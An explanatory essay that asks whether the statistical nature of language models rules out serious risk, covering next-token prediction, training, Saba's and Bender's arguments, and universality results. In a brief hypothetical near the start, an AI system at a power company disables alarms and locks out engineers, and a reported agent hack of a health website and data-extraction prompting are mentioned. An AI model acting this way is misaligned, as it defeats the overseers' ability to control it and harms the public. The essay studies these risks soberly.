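# Does the statistical nature of language models rule out serious risk?

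## How a language model works, and in what sense it is statistical

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of a text. People use products built around language models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to answer questions, write software and, increasingly, operate other programs. Because the underlying network learned by predicting text, some people describe it as "only statistics" or as "just predicting the next word", and some of these people conclude that nothing of this kind can be seriously dangerous. Their critics mostly accept that language models are statistical but dispute what follows from it. Both sides tend to leave "statistical" undefined, although the word has at least four meanings in this debate and language models do not clearly fit all of them.

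Serious risk means a real chance of large-scale harm. The EU's AI Act uses a similar idea when it singles out general-purpose models that pose "risks of large-scale harm", as the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of the field, notes. Suppose a power company connects a language model to its control software. An intruder could instruct the model to cut off a city's power, which would be misuse. The model could misread a fault log and cut off the power by mistake, which would be an accident. Or the company could tell the system to minimize alarms, and it could disable them and lock out the engineers who try to restore them. In that last case nobody asked for the harm and the system misread nothing, so the harm comes from the system's own actions, whether or not it intends anything. The *International AI Safety Report* groups accidents and a system's own actions under "malfunctions",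 which it divides into reliability challenges and possible loss of control, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. It also has a category for systemic risks, such as effects on jobs, which come more from wide adoption than from what any single system does.

### Counting words and computing probabilities

Language models read and write text in tokens. A token is a word or a part of a word. In English most tokens are whole words, while other languages break up more finely: Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, count 27 tokens in the twelve-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to 1. This is next-token prediction. In the textbook's running example the text so far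 is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. (The authors shrink the vocabulary to four words to keep the arithmetic visible.)

One way to get such numbers is to count. The bigram model, about the simplest language model there is, looks only at the previous word:

P(next word | previous word) = count(previous word followed by next word) / count(previous word)

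Jurafsky and Martin (2025) illustrate this with three sentences: "I am Sam", "Sam I am" and "I do not like green eggs and ham". The word "I" occurs three times and "am" follows it twice, so "am" gets a probability of 2/3 after "I". "Do" gets 1/3, and every other word gets zero. These zeros are a problem even with real data. In a collection of 9,332 questions about restaurants in Berkeley, most pairs of words never occur, and without some correction the model treats them all as impossible.

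The table grows exponentially with the number of previous words it covers. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words, a table that covers the previous two words needs a quadrillion entries, as the computer scientist Peter Norvig calculates in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*. Any fixed window of previous words is also too short for some sentences. The linguist Noam Chomsky made this point in 1957 with sentences of the form "She never, ever, ever, ever fiddles around with electrical equipment". With enough copies of "ever", "she" falls outside the window, so the model has no way to choose between "fiddle" and "fiddles".

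A neural network replaces the table with a long calculation, which Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, set out for non-specialists. Each token first becomes a list of numbers. Layers of small units then transform these lists. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the outcome to the next layer. In the transformer, the dominant design, every layer also performs an operation called attention, which mixes information from other tokens into each token's list. That is how "she" can still affect the verb after a long run of "ever". At the end the network produces a raw score u for every token in the vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

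p(token i) = exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)

Scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 give the four probabilities quoted above for "So long and thanks for".

Training sets a language model's weights, which are adjustable numbers that no programmer chooses. Llama 3.1 405B, an openly available model, has 405 billion of them and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. Nobody specified in advance what the weights would come to represent, so researchers have to study trained models to find out.

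### The loss

Training needs a measure of how badly the network is predicting, and for language models that measure is the cross-entropy loss. At each position in the training text, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Over a stretch of T tokens, as Jurafsky and Martin define it, the loss is the average:

L = (1/T) Σₜ −log p(true token at t+1 | tokens 1 to t)

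Suppose the training text contains "So long and thanks for all the". The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, so the loss at that position is −ln 0.44, or 0.82. After "all", it gives "the" a probability of 0.77, for a loss of 0.26. The average loss over these two predictions is 0.54. If the text had continued with "that", which the model gave a probability of only 0.08, the loss at that position would have been 2.53. Gradient descent adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this for each batch of text through the whole corpus. This first stage of training is called pretraining.

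The loss formula has no term for truth or harm, so a false sentence in the corpus counts as much as a true one. It also has no term for how the network arrives at its predictions. The network can lower its loss on the sentence "The square root of 4 is 2" equally well by memorising the phrase or by learning to compute square roots.

### Turning probabilities into text

To generate text, a program picks one token from the distribution, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. One method, greedy decoding, always picks the most probable token. This involves no chance, so the same model with the same input produces the same text every time. Greedy output tends to be generic and repetitive, so most products use sampling, which picks each token at random according to its probability.

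A setting called temperature controls how likely the program is to draw a lower-scoring word. The program divides every score by the temperature before it applies softmax, and the model's weights don't change. At a temperature of 1, the probability of "all" stays at 0.44. At 0.5 it rises to 0.59, and at 0.1 to 0.95, so the program almost always picks "all". At 10 the four words are almost equally likely, with probabilities between 0.23 and 0.27.

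### Later training changes the same weights

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does little else reliably. For a 2026 column in The Argument, *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, the journalist Kelsey Piper gave GPT-2, a small base model from 2019, a question about who was president in 1880. GPT-2 continued the sentence with invented details about a president who resigned under fire. On web pages, a fragment like Piper's often leads into more prose, so training would favour a continuation.

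Developers therefore keep training the model. In instruction tuning, they use the same loss on a collection of instructions paired with good responses. Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the model produces whole responses, each response is scored, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable. The score can come from human preferences between two answers or from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is correct. Preference scores are only as good as the comparisons behind them. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an example from a public dataset in which the question was whether ketchup counts as a smoothie. The preferred answer falsely claimed that Americans call all bottled processed foods smoothies. It won because the alternative was just "Yes".

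Fine-tuning (any further training of a pretrained model) and reinforcement learning update the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills. For this reason, Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, rejects some people's picture of this later training as a polite mask over an unchanged core. His example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with published weights. Part of its political censorship is in filters on the company's servers, which can cut off an answer midway, and part is in the weights. Outside groups fine-tuned those weights on uncensored answers and got versions that refused less and could still reason, so the censorship in the weights is substantial but can be changed.

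Piper thinks the label "next-token predictor" no longer fits the chat models people use, which have been through reinforcement learning. A reader replied under her column that every language model predicts tokens at every stage, and that fine-tuning only shifts the distribution. The reader is right about the form of the output, as Jurafsky and Martin would agree, but Piper is right that the probabilities now mean something different. A probability of 0.44 in a base model estimates how often people would write that token next, whereas after reinforcement learning it is how readily the model will produce the token, given what earned rewards in the past. Piper attributes the models' ability to the later training and the reader attributes it to the base model, but neither offers a measurement.

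### The deployed system

Lin distinguishes the training objective from the deployed system. "Trained to predict the next token" describes how developers fitted the weights. Users interact with a larger system that includes a model trained in several stages, hidden instructions that precede the user's text, a sampling rule, filters, and often tools such as a search engine. The *International AI Safety Report* separates GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that contains it. Lin thinks any claim about capability or risk should specify the whole system.

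Access to outside information can make a language model much more accurate. Lin cites a test of up-to-date factual questions on which GPT-4's accuracy rose by between 33 and 49 per cent, relative to its unaided score, when the prompt included retrieved search results. He also cites GeneGPT, a model with access to genetics databases, which scored 0.83 on a genomics test where models without tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. The GPT-4 comparison isolates the effect of outside information better because it uses the same model throughout.

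An agent is a model run in a loop, in which software carries out the model's outputs as actions and feeds the results back to it. Jurafsky and Martin give an example from an early design called ReAct. The model is asked which device, other than the Apple Remote, can control the program that the remote was made for. It outputs a search command for the remote, and the software runs the search and adds the result to the model's input. The result contains the program's name, Front Row, and the model outputs a search for it. That search fails but returns a few similar titles. The model then outputs a search for "Front Row (software)", which returns the right article, and answers that the keyboard's function keys can control the program.

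When a language model takes actions, the network still assigns probabilities to tokens at every step, as it does in a chat. Jurafsky and Martin say the only technical difference is that the model can also generate actions. The consequences differ much more than the technique, because a command can place an order or delete a file, and the next prediction starts from the result.

### Four meanings of "statistical"

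A system can be statistical in the sense that data shaped it. Every language model is statistical in this sense, but so are many other things. Norvig, who defines a statistical model this way, points out that Newton's law of gravity qualifies because physicists estimate its constant G from noisy experiments. The law is still fully deterministic once G is set.

"Statistical" can also mean that the output is a set of probabilities. This too is true of every language model, because the last step of the calculation is softmax or a similar function, and later training doesn't remove it.

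Some people use "statistical" to mean that a model's output is random. Whether it is random depends on the settings. Most products do sample from the model's probabilities, but an operator can remove that randomness by switching to greedy decoding, which doesn't change the model or what it knows.

Arguments about danger rely mostly on the remaining meaning of "statistical", that a system tracks only surface correlations, such as which words tend to appear near which, and captures nothing of the structure behind them. People often use the slogan "stochastic parrot" as shorthand for this view. Unlike being trained on data or outputting probabilities, it is an empirical claim about what training produced, and researchers dispute it. Millière and Buckner give the careful version of the sceptical case, in which models do well on problems that resemble their training examples but fail to generalise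 reliably beyond them. In its favour, models that solve advanced mathematics have made mistakes on variations of the trick question about a kilogram of metal and a kilogram of feathers. Against it, Millière and Buckner cite an experiment with models whose training text always placed the verb right next to its subject. These models still made the verb agree with its subject in new sentences where many words came between the two, which matching neighbouring words would not explain.

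Chomsky's objection was sound for models that look back a fixed number of words. Norvig agrees, but denies that it applies to probabilistic models in general. The training loss cannot show whether today's networks have memorised phrases or learned general rules, because both reduce it, so the evidence has to come from the trained models themselves.

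## The argument that a statistical system cannot be seriously dangerous

People who think language models are too statistical to be dangerous seldom spell the argument out. Usually they say that a model "only predicts the next word" and let the listener fill in the rest. Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. Language models are statistical systems.
2. Statistical systems lack some property X.
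3. Nothing that lacks X can pose a serious risk.
4. Therefore language models pose no serious risk.

The argument is valid as long as "statistical" and X keep the same meaning throughout. It is invalid if, for example, premise 1 means that models output probabilities while premise 2 is about systems that track only surface correlations.

Sceptics differ on what X is. Some say it is understanding, others a grasp of truth, and others goals or intentions. The choice affects which premise is harder to defend. If X is understanding in a rich human sense, many people will accept premise 2, but things like computer worms, which understand nothing and do plenty of damage, are a problem for premise 3. If X is something more modest, such as the ability to check whether an action worked, premise 3 looks much more plausible, but an experiment could refute premise 2.

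Critics can also reject the argument for incompatible reasons. Someone convinced that language models understand nothing can still deny premise 3, but a critic who thinks only an intelligent system could be a serious threat can accept premise 3 and deny one of the other two.

### Walid Saba's version

Walid Saba, a research scientist at Northeastern University, gives an unusually explicit version of this argument in *How Did Scientists Succumb to Aunt Edna?*, a post on the blog of the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*. He tries to reassure an imaginary aunt who has heard on the news that AI may wipe out humanity. The post is undated but probably from 2023, since it discusses GPT-4 and cites work from that year.

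Saba calls language models a monumental achievement and thinks they refute many earlier opinions about what machines could never do. But he objects that they are statistical models of the regularities in what people write. He argues that they take in text and cannot decide which parts of it are true. He also thinks that making them bigger won't help, because the defect comes from the architecture of deep neural networks and the way developers train them. If he is right, his argument applies to future language models of this kind as well as GPT-4.

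He then limits the question to danger that comes from intelligence, setting aside harm from hurricanes and from people who misuse knives or nuclear energy. An entity is dangerous in this sense only if it can decide to do harm. In his view, current AI cannot, because it has no beliefs, desires or intentions.

Saba adds a second argument, which he thinks works even if a language model could somehow form a plan. Suppose that some entity E can cause harm. Then, slightly condensed, his steps are:

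1. E has to devise a plan to achieve its goal G, which is to cause harm.
2. The plan has subgoals g₁, g₂, …, gₙ.
3. Before E moves on to g₂, it has to know that it has accomplished g₁.
4. To know that, it has to know what is true now that was not true before.
5. E cannot decide what is true, so the supposition that it can cause harm is false.

Saba holds that a language model cannot settle what is true in the world outside it, or even what it knows itself, because it "only computes multiplication and weighted addition." A system trying to black out a city, for example, might first need to get an operator's password, then switch off the alarms, then open the circuit breakers. Going after the alarms is pointless until the password works, so the system needs some way to check that it does. A human intruder would try to log in and look at the screen, but on Saba's view a language model has no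 equivalent of looking.

In one argument X is having mental states, and in the other it is being able to tell what is true, which the argument links to harm through planning. The arguments can fail separately. For example, a car's navigation system registers a missed turn and works out a new route, but few people would credit it with desires. The planning argument is also not specific to harm. If it is sound, a language model should be just as unable to carry out a harmless plan of several steps. The ReAct agent described earlier, which tried again after a failed search, is therefore at least awkward for step 5.

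Saba's argument exempts a good deal of risk. He grants that people might be gullible enough to believe everything a model tells them and be harmed as a result. Of the three ways a language model at a power company could cut off a city, his argument plainly does not cover the intruder who gives the model instructions. It probably does not cover the misread fault log either, since he would presumably blame the company for trusting the model. That leaves only the case in which the system disables the alarms and locks out the engineers. Saba still concludes that language models "can never be harmful", a much broader claim than his argument supports.

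### A sceptic in 2026

People were still making a related argument in late 2026, after agents had broken into real computer systems. In spiked's *What everyone gets wrong about AI* (2026), Norman Lewis responds to a newspaper report that an OpenAI agent had hacked an Australian government health website and gone undetected for months. Lewis calls the breach serious, but he says that no machine has demonstrated consciousness, understanding, desire or intention. He thinks the belief that AI poses an existential danger grew out of language that treats computation as thought. He says an agent's "goals" are success conditions that software engineers specified. He attributes the hack to human stupidity and possibly to poor engineering and weak security.

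Lewis has the same sort of X as Saba but draws a narrower conclusion. He has just called one of these systems' break-ins serious, so he can't say they are harmless. Instead, he denies that AI is escaping human control. He argues in part that the newspaper contradicts itself when it describes agents as bots that work independently on human instructions. This isn't obviously a contradiction, since a contractor also works on instructions and still decides how to do the job, sometimes badly. Even if people deserve all the blame, that doesn't settle how dangerous the system is, just as a badly designed bridge may collapse even though its engineers are at fault.

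Other sceptics distinguish more clearly between these questions. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Cal Newport denies that Anthropic and OpenAI can create superintelligent AI, but he does not conclude that their work is safe.

### The "stochastic parrots" paper

The best-known slogan for the statistical view, "stochastic parrot", comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), a paper about the dangers of language models. "Stochastic" means governed by chance. The paper describes a language model as a system that haphazardly stitches together sequences of words from its training data, using probabilities of how they combine, "without any reference to meaning". It appeared before ChatGPT, when GPT-3 was still a recent model.

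Bender and colleagues explain the danger by describing how people read. In conversation, people keep track of what the other person believes and is trying to say. Readers do the same with a stranger's text, so automatically that they do it even when nobody meant the text. In their account, a language model produces text without intention and without a model of the world or of the reader. The reader supplies the coherence and then mistakes it for the writer's. The absence of intention and of these models is therefore part of what makes the output risky, because people treat text that nobody vouches for as though somebody did.

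Some of the cases Bender and colleagues describe involve deliberate misuse. Researchers McGuffie and Newhouse had GPT-3 write in the persona of a conspiracy theorist, and reported that every example they published came from their first or second attempt. An extremist group could easily fill a message board with such posts and make a potential recruit feel surrounded by like-minded people. If recruitment rises, others may suffer violence. In another case, nobody intended any harm. A Palestinian man wrote "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook, translation software rendered it as "attack them" in Hebrew, and Israeli police arrested him. Bender and colleagues expect more fluent systems to make such errors harder to spot, since smooth prose over a longer passage can hide the signs of a mistake.

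They also describe a feedback loop in which models reproduce stereotypes and abusive language from their training data, people publish the output, and later models train on it.

A few of the dangers don't depend on fluency. An attacker can prompt a model to output personal details that it memorised in training, and larger models are more vulnerable to this. The first danger the paper discusses is environmental. It cites an estimate that training one model, including an automated search for its design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person.

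How much of this counts as serious risk is debatable. The arrest harmed one man, and the recruitment campaign was still hypothetical. But the paper gives a clear reason to doubt premise 3, because Bender and colleagues accept that language models understand nothing and derive many of the dangers from that lack of understanding. Saba could answer that these are cases of misuse and gullibility, which he exempted. That would be partly fair, but it would make much of the disagreement one about words. He would call the translation software harmless and its readers gullible, while Bender and colleagues think people will predictably read fluent text this way and want developers to plan for it. For instance, they recommend that before building anything, a team imagine that the project has failed and work backwards to the causes.

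Gebru, Bender and their colleagues do share Saba's impatience with talk of machine minds. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Their reply, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023), said that the letter steered attention towards imaginary "powerful digital minds" and away from the exploitation of workers, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Margaret Mitchell, one of the four authors, also objected to the letter's priorities, calling "ignoring active harms right now" a privilege that some people don't have.

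Gebru and colleagues dismiss the risk of serious harm from a system's own actions on the grounds that it is hypothetical, that it distracts from present harms, and that blaming a machine excuses its builders. They don't argue that a statistical system is unable to do great harm. Their practical conclusion is also very different from Saba's. He tells Aunt Edna to make a nice cup of tea and sleep well, while they want laws that make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products output.

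Bender's later remarks treat the phrase as a description. In WHYY's 2024 radio feature *Artificial voices sound like us, but they lack fundamental qualities*, Bender calls it "a way to make vivid the notion" that these systems don't understand. In the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) discusses a 2022 post in which OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote "I am a stochastic parrot and so r u". Bender interprets the post as an attempt to defuse a "recharacterization" of OpenAI's chatbot that undercuts the company's claim to be building artificial intelligence. Premise 2 depends on whether such a description is true of language models, but the description doesn't cover how much harm they can do.

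The same goes for advice on wording. *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization* (Bender and Inie, 2026) recommends describing systems by what people build or use them to do, and assigning agency to those people. Lewis praises this approach and uses it to argue against fears of existential danger. But a writer could follow the advice exactly and still report that a company's software had shut down a power grid.

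Even sympathetic readers now find parts of the 2021 definition hard to defend. Eryk Salvaggio (2026), an artist who teaches a course on AI, examines it sentence by sentence. He accepts that a model has no message of its own to send, but he is less convinced by the claim that its text reflects no model of the reader's state of mind, because training on human feedback fits the text to an imagined reader. He uses the phrase in a weaker sense, for systems that produce fluent text with no informed intention and operate without accountability. This gives up some of premise 2 but keeps the point that the 2021 paper's warnings mostly rely on, which is that nobody is accountable for the text.

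### The complaint that the slogan misleads people about risk

Many people use the phrase "stochastic parrot" as a reason not to worry, whatever it originally meant. When the technologist Louis Rosenberg wrote in Big Think that the public was in denial about the risks of AI, readers replied that today's systems are only stochastic parrots, structurally incapable of reasoning. In a second article, Rosenberg calls this an outdated story drawn from a widely misinterpreted paper, and fears that it gives people "a false sense of security" about superintelligence. He has argued for a decade that society should slow the development of superintelligent systems.

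He replies mainly to premise 2. He points to experiments in which language models appear to have built internal models of what their training text describes, and to problems they solve without having seen them before. One of his own examples is rather weak. He asked Google's Gemini 3 how to change a tyre with a broken wrench and some household objects, and it proposed pushing a metal water bottle into a rusted pipe to strengthen it, then wrapping the pipe in tape. Rosenberg finds this creative, but it is doubtful that the bottle would fit. The study that inspired his test used 1,600 such problems and found that GPT-4 could rival people but proposed more solutions that wouldn't work.

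Rosenberg has another reply that doesn't depend on what is inside the model. A single-celled organism senses nutrients by a noisy, statistical process, and it finds food because that process is part of a feedback loop that steers it. Rosenberg thinks intelligence is a property of the loop. If he is right, calling the model statistical leaves out the part of the system that matters, and an agent has such a loop by definition.

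In The Argument, Kelsey Piper accuses journalists of "highbrow misinformation", a term Joseph Heath coined for claims about climate change that are rarely false in a technical sense but mislead well-read people. Piper's main target is a 2025 essay in The Atlantic by Tyler Austin Harper, who wrote that language models do not and cannot understand anything. According to Piper, Harper has kept promoting the essay as a rebuttal to the claim that AI will soon transform employment. This is the argument that a statistical system cannot pose a serious risk, applied to the job market.

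Piper, unlike Bender and colleagues, seems to accept the step from mechanism to safety. If the slogan were true, Piper writes, it would be grounds to dismiss warnings that AIs might act against human interests. Piper therefore uses the point about later training to attack premise 1. Relying on that attack is risky, because anyone who gives the reply that Piper's reader gave will appear to have won the argument. Piper does not think that dropping the slogan is enough to justify alarm, and allows that there are reasons to believe AI will never develop the kind of will that could turn against people.

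Neither Rosenberg nor Piper measures how the slogan affects public opinion. Rosenberg relies on the replies to an article, and Piper on what newspapers and magazines print. Gebru and colleagues have the opposite worry, that talk of machine minds makes people trust systems like ChatGPT uncritically, but they don't cite a survey either. Both effects could occur at once, since a person can rely on a chatbot for medical advice and still be sure that such software will never do anything terrible.

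## What the phrase "just statistics" tells us

The argument from statistics to safety works only if calling a language model "statistical" or "a next-token predictor" rules out whatever property X the sceptic thinks danger requires, as calling an animal a mammal rules out gills. By itself, "next-token predictor" rules out almost nothing, for reasons of elementary mathematics.

### The chain rule of probability

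Suppose a student abroad has sent home 1,000 telegrams of three words each. Of these, 200 begin with "send", 50 begin with "send more", and 30 read "send more money". If the student's parents pull out a telegram at random, the probability that it reads "send more money" is 30/1,000, or 0.03. They can also get this number one word at a time:

P(send more money) = P(send) × P(more | send) × P(money | send more)

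= 200/1,000 × 50/200 × 30/50 = 0.03

The vertical bar means "given". The 200s and 50s cancel, so the answer comes out right whatever the counts are. This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds for texts of any length:

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

A forger who knew all these probabilities could draw a first word, then a second word given the first, then a third given both, and the forgeries would have the same mix of messages as the real telegrams. In that sense the student is a next-word predictor too, but that description doesn't explain how the student writes. Presumably the student decides to ask for money before choosing the word "send". The rule also works backwards. If 60 telegrams end in "money" and 40 end in "more money", then 60/1,000 × 40/60 × 30/40 is also 0.03, so "previous-word predictor" describes the student just as accurately.

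For any source of text, some next-token predictor reproduces it exactly. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) call this the "chain-rule-of-probability defense" of language models in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*. A perfect predictor of a grandmaster's moves would play chess as well as the grandmaster, and a perfect predictor of a fraudster's emails would write emails that fooled as many people. So we can't tell whether a system plans, understands or deceives from the fact that it produces text one token at a time.

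The chain rule guarantees only that a perfect predictor exists as a mathematical object, and real models make mistakes. Some critics argue that these mistakes must accumulate. If each token has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, and one wrong token spoils the answer, then the chance of producing 200 tokens without an error is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. Bachmann and Nagarajan reply that a program could check the output and backtrack after an error. They worry more that training may not produce an accurate predictor at all. They demonstrate this with a simple route-finding puzzle whose only hard step is choosing the right path at the start. Models trained on the correct route one step at a time learned to follow a path but not to choose the right one. This limitation is real, but they had to specify a training method and a task to find it, and the phrase "just statistics" doesn't specify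 either.

### Any computation, in principle

A sceptic could accept all this and still think that a language model is too simple a machine to arrive at the right probabilities. Saba's remark about multiplication and weighted addition seems to rest on this idea. Computer scientists usually judge what a type of machine can compute by comparing it with a Turing machine, an imaginary device that Alan Turing described in the 1930s. It reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape by following a fixed table of rules. According to the Church–Turing thesis, which nearly all computer scientists accept, every step-by-step procedure has a Turing machine that can carry it out, given enough time and tape. A system that can imitate every Turing machine is computationally universal. An ordinary laptop would be universal if its memory were unlimited.

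*Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) showed that Gemini 1.5 Pro, a language model that Google had already released, is universal if someone runs it in a slightly unusual loop. The memory is a string of symbols, which can be much longer than anything the model could read at once. At each step the model receives a long prompt that lists the rules, followed by the two symbols at the front of the string. A program adds the model's answer to the back of the string and moves on by one symbol. If the model just repeats the front symbol, the string rotates unchanged. Other rules change a symbol, and a few make the string longer, so the system doesn't run out of memory. The researchers translated a known universal Turing machine into 2,027 of these rules. They then turned off all randomness and tested Gemini on every rule, and it got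 all of them right.

Other results concern the transformer design in general. A transformer that has to answer immediately can solve only a limited class of problems, because it has a fixed number of layers however long the question is. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) explains how a transformer can solve more problems when it can write intermediate tokens and read them back, a practice known as chain of thought. If the number of intermediate tokens grows polynomially with the length of the input, an idealised transformer can solve exactly the problems that a conventional computer can solve in polynomial time. With no cap on the number of tokens, it can simulate any Turing machine.

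Many of these proofs use a simplified form of attention. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proved universality for the softmax form that real models use. Another complaint is that the proofs assume unrealistically precise numbers. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) constructed transformers that tolerate rounding, provided the network grows slightly as the computation gets longer. By the paper's estimate, a common 16-bit number format would be precise enough for texts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens.

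Multiplication and weighted addition, with a few simple functions in between, are enough for any computation if the outputs are fed back in as inputs. This weakens any argument from the arithmetic alone that a language model cannot check whether it has achieved a subgoal.

These theorems show what is possible in principle, not what training produces. In most of the proofs, the researchers pick the weights themselves. Brösamle and Eckstein warn that a network that can represent a solution can't necessarily learn it, and note that transformers are hard to train on some simple tasks their theorem covers. They did find some agreement between theory and practice when they trained small transformers to solve Sudokus by systematic search. Models that regularly summarised their progress and continued from the summary reliably solved very hard puzzles, while models of the same size that kept their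 whole working in view failed once it got too long. The Gemini result doesn't depend on hand-picked weights, but the researchers supplied the program in the prompt, so it shows that the model can follow a table of rules, not that it can find a useful program on its own.

Universality also requires surprisingly little of a model. Schuurmans and colleagues prove that a 4-gram model, which only counts how often words follow the previous three, can simulate any Turing machine when it runs in the same kind of loop. Nobody would expect such a model to write coherent text, so most of the power seems to come from the loop and the unlimited memory. The researchers also conjecture that a language model with random weights, before any training, is almost certainly a universal computer already, though they call this conjecture extreme and have not proved it. If it is right, universality doesn't distinguish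 a trained model from an untrained one.

If a computer could do X, a sceptic is therefore wrong to say that a statistical system could never do it. The sceptic may well be right that today's models don't do X, but that claim needs evidence about those models.

### Where the inference goes wrong

People often move from "it is statistics" to "it cannot really do X" without noticing the missing step. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, call this the Redescription Fallacy. The fallacy is to argue that a system cannot have an ability because its operations can be described in less abstract and less flattering terms. By the same reasoning, a piano couldn't produce harmony because inside it there are only hammers hitting strings. That description is true, but harmony depends on which strings the hammers hit and when.

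Millière and Buckner think an argument of this kind is valid if it comes with evidence that a system of the type described is inherently unable to do the thing in question. For example, once you know that a pinned cylinder plucks a music box's notes, you know that the box can't play whatever tune you request.

For language models, the closest thing to a pinned cylinder is a machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981. Its programmers have stored a sensible reply to everything anyone might say to it, and it looks up the right one. Philosophers call it Blockhead, and most agree that it isn't intelligent, however well it converses. Millière and Buckner suggest starting from the assumption that language models are Blockheads and then looking for evidence against it. They think the evidence refutes it, although models sometimes reproduce long passages of their training text. "It only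 looks up stored answers" is a much more useful claim than "it is just statistics", because a single good answer that nobody stored would count against it.

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, a book which argues that systems like ChatGPT have minds, concentrate on the word "just". It doesn't follow from Michael Jordan being a basketball player that he is just a basketball player. They find the same step in popular writing about AI, including an essay by Cal Newport that attributes ChatGPT's brilliance to "the relentless churning of endless multiplications". They also consider a version that supplies the missing premise:

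1. Language models are X, for example statistical text predictors.
2. Their X features fully explain everything they do.
3. Therefore language models are just X.

This argument is better, but Cappelen and Dever reject it too. They say nobody knows how to establish premise 2, for language models or for brains. They also present the sceptic with a dilemma. If "everything they do" includes understanding questions, the sceptic has admitted that language models understand. If it doesn't, the sceptic has assumed that they don't understand, which was the point at issue.

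The dilemma seems too quick, because a sceptic can describe what the system does in neutral terms. Clever Hans was a horse who appeared to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. Everyone could agree that he tapped the right number of times, whether or not they thought he could add. It then turned out that he stopped tapping when he noticed small involuntary movements by his trainer, and that he got the answers wrong when the trainer was away. This explained all the tapping and left no reason to think Hans could add, without assuming from the start that he couldn't.

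Premise 2 is therefore reasonable to try to prove, but proving it takes the kind of work that investigators did on Hans. They had to find the cue, remove it and see whether his performance collapsed. Newport's essay does contain some claims of this more specific sort, such as that ChatGPT has no memory of past conversations. That claim was specific enough to become false when OpenAI added such a memory.

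The blogger Scott Alexander makes a different complaint in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, which he wrote after readers of Piper's column insisted that chatbots still run on next-token prediction. Alexander thinks these readers confuse levels of optimisation. Evolution selected human beings for survival and reproduction, but someone doing a maths problem isn't thinking about reproduction. Evolution produced a brain that can learn, and the person is using mathematics that brain has learned. In the same way, an AI company chooses a training method, and training adjusts the weights to predict tokens. The weights then carry out whatever procedure turned out to predict well, so "next-token prediction" describes what training rewarded rather than the procedure itself.

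His best example is a task that is pure token prediction. When a text has lines of fixed width, a model has to predict where the next line break will come. Researchers at Anthropic looked inside a Claude model and found that it represents the number of characters already in the line as a position on a curve that winds through six dimensions, and that it compares this with the line width by rotating the curve. No one would have expected this method from a description of the task as next-token prediction.

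### Marr's levels of explanation

The neuroscientist David Marr drew distinctions in his 1982 book *Vision* that make these complaints more exact. He held that understanding an information-processing system requires explaining it at three levels. The computational level is about what the system computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The algorithmic level is about how it represents its inputs and outputs, and the steps it takes to get from one to the other. The implementation level is about the physical parts that carry out those steps.

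One of his examples was a cash register. It does addition, which is the right operation partly because a bill shouldn't depend on the order in which the cashier rings up the goods. One register might work with decimal digits and carry from right to left, while another works in binary. Either could be made of cogs or chips. Someone who knows only about the cogs can't tell that the machine adds, and someone who knows only that it adds can't tell whether it uses decimals.

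Saying that a language model gives a probability for every possible next token describes it at the computational level, while saying that it multiplies and adds describes it at or near the implementation level. Sceptics and their critics mostly disagree about what happens between these two levels. For example, both descriptions are true of a model whether it has memorised a square root or calculates it.

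In Marr's terms, the Redescription Fallacy is usually an attempt to infer the algorithm from the implementation. The repaired "just an X" argument claims that a description at one level leaves nothing for the other levels to explain. By contrast, the claim that models track only surface correlations is about the algorithm, so experiments can test it.

Alexander's point fits Marr's levels less well, because the training objective is part of a system's history and Marr had no level for history. Tomaso Poggio, who had developed the levels with Marr, later proposed adding learning and evolution. At the level of learning, "it was trained to predict the next token" partly explains how the model came to have its algorithm. That explanation supports some specific predictions about where models go wrong, but it doesn't identify the algorithm.

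### The comparison with brains

Many people reply to "just statistics" that brains are just neurons. Sam Altman's post about being a stochastic parrot is a short version. The reply is good if it is meant to show that the sceptic's argument proves too much. A neuron adds up signals from other neurons and fires when the total is high enough, and that description doesn't mention thoughts. If such a description showed that a system can't think, people couldn't think either. The reply shows only that the inference is unreliable, as the piano example does, and it doesn't assume that brains and language models are alike.

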